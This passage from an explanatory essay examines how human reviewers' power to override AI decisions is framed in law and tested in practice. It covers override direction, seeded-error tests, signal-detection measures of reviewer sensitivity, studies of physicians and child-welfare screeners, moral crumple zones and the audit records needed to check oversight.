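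| Rule | What it asks for | Direction of the person's power |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing" | Left open |
| Canada's rule for federal agencies | For high-risk AI, a person must intervene in the process and make the final decision | Left open |
| Washington State's law on facial recognition | "Meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions | Left open |
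| Spain's VioGén procedure (2020) | Officers may correct the automatic risk level | Upward only |

The word "solely" in the European law leaves a gap, because an organisation may claim that its processing wasn't solely automated even if a clerk approves every decision without reading it. Green says oversight policies in general create a "regulatory loophole", because they make a flawed algorithm look acceptable and let agencies blame a junior employee when it fails. The Canadian wording is stricter because a person must make the final decision, but it doesn't require that person to think about it. Washington's "meaningful" seems to require thought, but doesn't define how much is enough.

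Green's other criticism is that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. This is a fair criticism of laws that take the ability for granted, but it is too strong as a general rule. The better bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city improved on their tool, and merchants, lenders or doctors with real private information might too.

Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification before the agency could start. This would catch a veto that has no effect in practice earlier than a court case could. It would also be slow, and an agency may find it hard to produce evidence about reviewers before it has any reviewers. A limited trial could provide that evidence, though the trial itself might need approval under Green's proposal.

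The EU's AI Act goes further than the older European law by requiring a person who can actually override the system. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) says this person needs competence, training and authority, and complains that nobody explains how a company should arrange it. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

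Any of the choices described above could make a power to override one-sided in practice. A company could let staff reverse refusals with one click but require a written report before they reverse an approval, or it could do the opposite. Staff have the authority to override under both arrangements, but applicants would fare very differently.

Whether the law should specify which way a human can override a decision depends on whom it is meant to protect. If it is meant to protect the person a decision is about, the reviewer must at least be able to improve the outcome for that person. The law could ensure this by requiring human approval only for refusals, detentions and other harmful decisions. But then nobody would check decisions that mistakenly favour the person, such as approving a loan that the borrower can't repay.

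That approach gives no clear answer when a decision concerns two people with opposed interests. VioGén's upward-only rule protected the woman who reported violence, but it did not protect the man from a score that was too high. Martinez and colleagues note that judges may also use the score when they decide on protection orders or pretrial detention. A judge is free to disagree with it, but an officer who knew the case and thought the risk level too high had no formal way to lower it first.

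## How human vetoes over AI decisions are tested

An organisation can let its reviewers change an AI decision in either direction and still not know whether they catch mistakes. It usually knows only the override rate. If 2% of decisions are overturned, the system may be right 98% of the time, reviewers may not be checking the decisions, or managers may have told reviewers not to interfere. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), describes how Poland's public employment offices used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to change a category, but some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

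A high override rate doesn't show that a veto works either. Green notes that under European and British data protection guidance, decisions may count as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An office could avoid that label by overturning decisions at random. Suppose 40 of 200 decisions are wrong and a reviewer overturns 20 this way. On average she corrects 4 wrong decisions and reverses 16 right ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 40 to 52.

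### Planting known mistakes

In a seeded-error test, the tester mixes deliberately wrong decisions into a reviewer's ordinary work and counts how many the reviewer overturns. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) recommends this test to any executive who reports human oversight as a safeguard. The tester must also count how many correct decisions the reviewer overturns, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted mistake. Anthropic's test, in which only 13.6% of paid testers refused a planted command, did not measure how often they wrongly refused correct ones.

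*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

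Twelve mistakes in 40 is probably more than a hospital would tolerate in a working product. Reviewers who meet many mistakes may start looking for them, so a test like this could make them seem more alert than they normally are. Planting mistakes less often makes the test take longer. If one decision in 100 contains a planted mistake, a reviewer who handles 50 decisions a day needs 80 working days to see 40 planted mistakes.

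If the reviewer approves a planted mistake, the tester also has to stop it before it affects someone. Closed cases with known outcomes are safer, if the reviewer can't recognise them. The test should use the normal screen, including any explanations the system gives. The EDPS paper cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong recommendations came with easily understood explanations.

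### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a reviewer checks 200 AI decisions, of which 40 are wrong. She overturns 24 of the wrong ones and 16 of the 160 correct ones. Her review reduces the number of wrong decisions only from 40 to 32, because she missed 16 mistakes and added 16 new ones. Yet her override rate is 20%, the same as the AI's error rate, which could make her review look perfect.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to this kind of task. The theory separately measures how well a person distinguishes wrong decisions from correct ones and how readily she overturns decisions in general. It assumes that every decision seems wrong to her to some degree, and that this degree follows one bell curve for wrong decisions and another for correct ones. Wrong decisions seem more wrong on average, but the two curves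 overlap.

Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. At zero she is guessing. The criterion, $c$, is how strong an impression must be before she overturns a decision, measured from the midpoint between the curves. A positive criterion means that she is reluctant to overturn, and a negative one that she is quick to. If $H$ is the share of wrong decisions she overturns and $F$ the share of correct ones,

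$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area below it. Here $H$ is 0.6 and $F$ is 0.1, which gives $z$ values of 0.25 and −1.28. Her sensitivity is therefore 1.53 and her criterion 0.51.

If she became less reluctant to overturn the AI, so that her criterion fell to zero while her sensitivity stayed the same, she would catch about 31 of the 40 mistakes but overturn about 35 correct decisions. That would leave 44 wrong decisions, more than the 40 there would be without any review. Because the AI is usually right, she should need fairly strong evidence before overturning it. If both kinds of error are equally bad, her best criterion is about 0.90, which would leave about 30 wrong decisions.

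Raising her sensitivity would help more, but it requires finding out why she misses things. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as signal detection, lists possible causes that include poorly designed screens, too little time, and gaps in attention or training.

### Testing each direction separately

Now suppose the AI was deciding applications, and the 40 mistakes were 20 wrong approvals and 20 wrong denials. The reviewer caught 18 of the wrong approvals but only 6 of the wrong denials, a difference that the pooled score of 24 out of 40 doesn't show. With so few cases the individual rates are rough (6 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 54%), but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

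She may be bad at recognising wrong denials, or she may recognise them and hesitate to act. To tell these apart, the tester needs to know which correct decisions she overturned. The next table assumes 80 correct approvals and 80 correct denials, and divides her 16 mistaken overrides in two different ways. (In the lower row, her zero counts as half an override, a common fix, because the formula has no value for zero.)

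| Correct decisions she overturned | AI approved: sensitivity | AI approved: criterion | AI denied: sensitivity | AI denied: criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 approvals, 8 denials | 2.56 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 16 approvals, no denials | 2.12 | −0.22 | 1.97 | 1.51 |

In the upper row, the reviewer is much worse at telling wrong denials from correct ones than at judging approvals, so better information or training might help. In the lower row, she judges both about equally well but demands far more evidence before reversing a denial. Training her to spot bad denials would then probably do little, and her employer should look at what happens to reviewers who approve someone the AI rejected.

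Her review increases the number of wrong denials in both rows. In the upper row, wrong approvals fall from 20 to 10, but wrong denials rise from 20 to 22 because she leaves 14 in place and adds 8 by overturning correct approvals. In the lower row, wrong approvals fall to 2 and wrong denials rise to 30. Both rows end with 32 wrong decisions in total.

These measures require an agreed right answer, and people don't always agree on whether a decision was a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a hiring system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which could break a fairness rule set by the system's provider. But the difference is one person, and a reviewer might reasonably let the result stand.

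Experiments can still test whether reviewers respond to unfairness in general. The EDPS paper summarises experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending that used two AI systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first.

### Physicians and a failing AI

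*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians notice when an AI gets worse. The 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They read that the AI was 96% accurate, but its recommendations were right in 90% of cases in the first block of ten, then 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was broken.

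Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants overrode it 58% of the time. Always accepting its answer would have scored zero. Only 12.5% of participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes.

Half the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and it is supposed to stop people from anchoring on that answer. In the last block, this group scored 52%, and the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. The difference is only about one sound in ten, with 24 people in each group, so it is safer to conclude that classifying first didn't help than that it did harm.

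This group's accuracy before seeing the AI's answer did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation for the final scores. In the last block, anyone whose first answer differed from the AI's was right, but some of them then switched. The group had also become less confident in its first answers, although they were no worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI.

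The participants made the opposite mistake in the first block, where their accuracy was 81% and the AI's was 90%. They must have overturned between about 10% and 21% of the AI's correct recommendations, depending on how many participants caught its one error.

Schlicker and colleagues propose counting oversight as successful if the human and AI together do better than the AI alone, or at least as well as the human alone. The first standard is too easy to meet when the AI is failing. In the last block, the physicians beat an AI that was never right, but they would have done better without it. An organisation should check both standards and switch the system off if people do better alone.

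The AI called a normal heart abnormal 12 times and an abnormal heart normal 8 times. The published accuracy figures pool both kinds of error, so they don't show whether physicians were more willing to overrule a false alarm or a false reassurance. The data are public, so someone could check. The trial left out most of what a doctor would normally know, such as the patient's vital signs and general condition. The AI also failed faster and more completely than most real systems would.

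### Screeners who caught the errors

The fault that showed Allegheny County's child-welfare screeners incorrect scores provided a natural test. Database queries had sometimes wrongly returned zeros for facts about the family. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions on 11,802 reports, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate.

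When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 out of 20, screeners investigated almost 60% of the reports whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. They seem to have been right, since more than half of the investigated reports with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

Screeners were less good at catching scores that were too high. Investigation rates barely changed for overestimated reports, except at the top of the scale, where a supervisor had to approve any decision not to investigate. Screeners investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool flagged at the top of the scale, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They therefore rejected 43% of the mistaken flags and fewer than 34% of the correct ones, a modest difference. The corresponding sensitivity is at least 0.24, and it is below 1 unless most of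 the flags were mistaken. These figures somewhat understate the screeners' skill, because some families with a mistaken flag will still have needed an investigation.

One explanation for the asymmetry is caution, since a missed case of abuse is worse for a screener than a needless visit. The type of fault may also explain it. When a score was too low because the tool had lost a family's history, anyone who opened the file could easily see the error and correct for it. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of mistakes in Maryland's sentencing recommendations, where the asymmetry was reversed. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but followed ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences.

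The pattern would look much the same if screeners had ignored the score and read the files, as they did before the tool existed. They did not ignore it completely, since the investigation rate for reports that deserved the top flag rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it. But their success probably owed a lot to being able to check the score against the call and the records, and to having learned the job without a score. Screeners who start now may not develop the same skill, and the physicians in the heart-sound trial had no second source to check against.

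### Green's case against oversight rules

Green objects that oversight rules make flawed tools look acceptable, so even careful tests might not satisfy him. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, but allowed judges to use it at sentencing if they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and the court's doubts still apply to one that is.

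Oversight also lets an agency defend a tool in two incompatible ways. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then described it as only a "second opinion" when people objected.

Green wants agencies to provide evidence from laboratory tests before they adopt a tool. The tests would start with ordinary people, which is quick and cheap, and then move to the professionals who would use the tool. Agencies would keep tracking overrides after adopting the tool.

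Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, read the evidence as mixed and propose four conditions for effective oversight: reviewers need a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to use their own judgement, and intentions that suit the role. Poland's advisers lacked the freedom, and the physicians arguably lacked information. When oversight fails a test, the cause may therefore be something an employer can fix. Green could accept this and still insist that the agency fix the problem before using the tool on anyone.

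*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments. A checklist can confirm that a company has a stop button and has warned its staff about automation bias, which Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions, but not that the staff resist this bias. Experiments can show whether they do, but they require specialists, and the results may not apply to another workplace or remain valid after a software update or a change of staff. The cost might lead small firms to give up on AI altogether. The paper suggests using a checklist first and an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. That seems sensible when the stakes are low, but a checklist alone is not enough for decisions such as detention.

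Green also says that if officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or drop it. That advice doesn't cover a decent tool that breaks after approval, as Allegheny County's did. A person who can catch such a failure is worth having even if she rarely improves on the tool when it works. Green's laboratory tests would reveal that ability only if they included a broken version of the tool.

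His strongest point is that seeded-error tests cannot show whether a system should be used at all. Reviewers might catch every false match in a facial recognition system that the police should not have, and this good oversight would make the system harder to oppose.

### The moral crumple zone

Reviewers who can't catch a system's mistakes may still take the blame for them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage that followed. A moral crumple zone is a situation in which people hold someone responsible for an action although she had limited control over the system that produced it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest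 human operator.

In a likely example that Green describes, Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, about 4 of every 100 matches are true. A detective who kept those 4 and rejected nine-tenths of the false matches would still be left with about ten false ones.

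When a human overseer fails to intervene, the company running the system may share the fault. In a case described in the EDPS paper, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. American investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time, and that Uber's design did too little to ensure that she was watching the road.

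Reputational cover is compatible with the crumple zone, in which people take the blame for an automated system's failures, because agreeing with an AI gives them only limited protection from blame. In the radiology experiment, half of the participants still sided with the patient when the AI had missed the same bleed as the radiologist.

Seeded-error tests can help assign blame more fairly. After an accident, an investigator could give the same case to 30 of the operator's colleagues, mixed in with their normal work. If 25 of them also approve it, disciplining the operator will not prevent the next accident. If only two do, the operator was probably careless. Without such a test, an organisation may trust a safeguard that doesn't exist. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, in The Straits Times, argues that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than a clear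 lack of it.

### The records an auditor needs

An auditor needs a record of the decisions that the reviewer let stand as well as those the reviewer overrode. In the worked example, a log of overrides alone would have 40 entries and include none of the 16 mistakes that the reviewer missed.

The system should also save its output exactly as the reviewer saw it. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the Allegheny fault because they had both the scores shown on screen and the data to recalculate them. They could not recreate the faulty scores for earlier calls, so part of their comparison of decisions before and after the tool was introduced used corrected scores.

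A lender could learn some of the missing outcomes by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. A court can hardly experiment like that, but an auditor who has the tool's scores and the judges' decisions can compare the two at equal release rates.

Someone outside the reviewers' team should keep the answer key for planted mistakes. The next table lists the minimum records to keep for every decision, whether or not anyone overrode it.

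| Record | What it lets an auditor check |
|---|---|
| The system's version, cut-off and inputs, and the output on the reviewer's screen | Whether the output was wrong, and whether a fault or a new cut-off changed the override rate |
| Every change to the inputs, with the output before and after | Hidden overrides |
| The changes the reviewer could make, and what would happen if she did nothing | Whether the rules determined the direction |
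| The other information she could see, and the time she spent | Whether she had a fair chance of catching a mistake |
| Her first view, if she gave one before seeing the output | Whether the AI changed her mind, and for better or worse |
| Her decision and reason, and any second reviewer's decision | The override rate by recommendation, for her and for her colleagues |
| Whether the case was planted, and the right answer | Sensitivity and criterion in each direction |
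| What happened afterwards, where anyone can know | Whether overrides improved decisions |
| The group the person concerned belongs to, stored separately | Whether reviewers treat similar cases differently |
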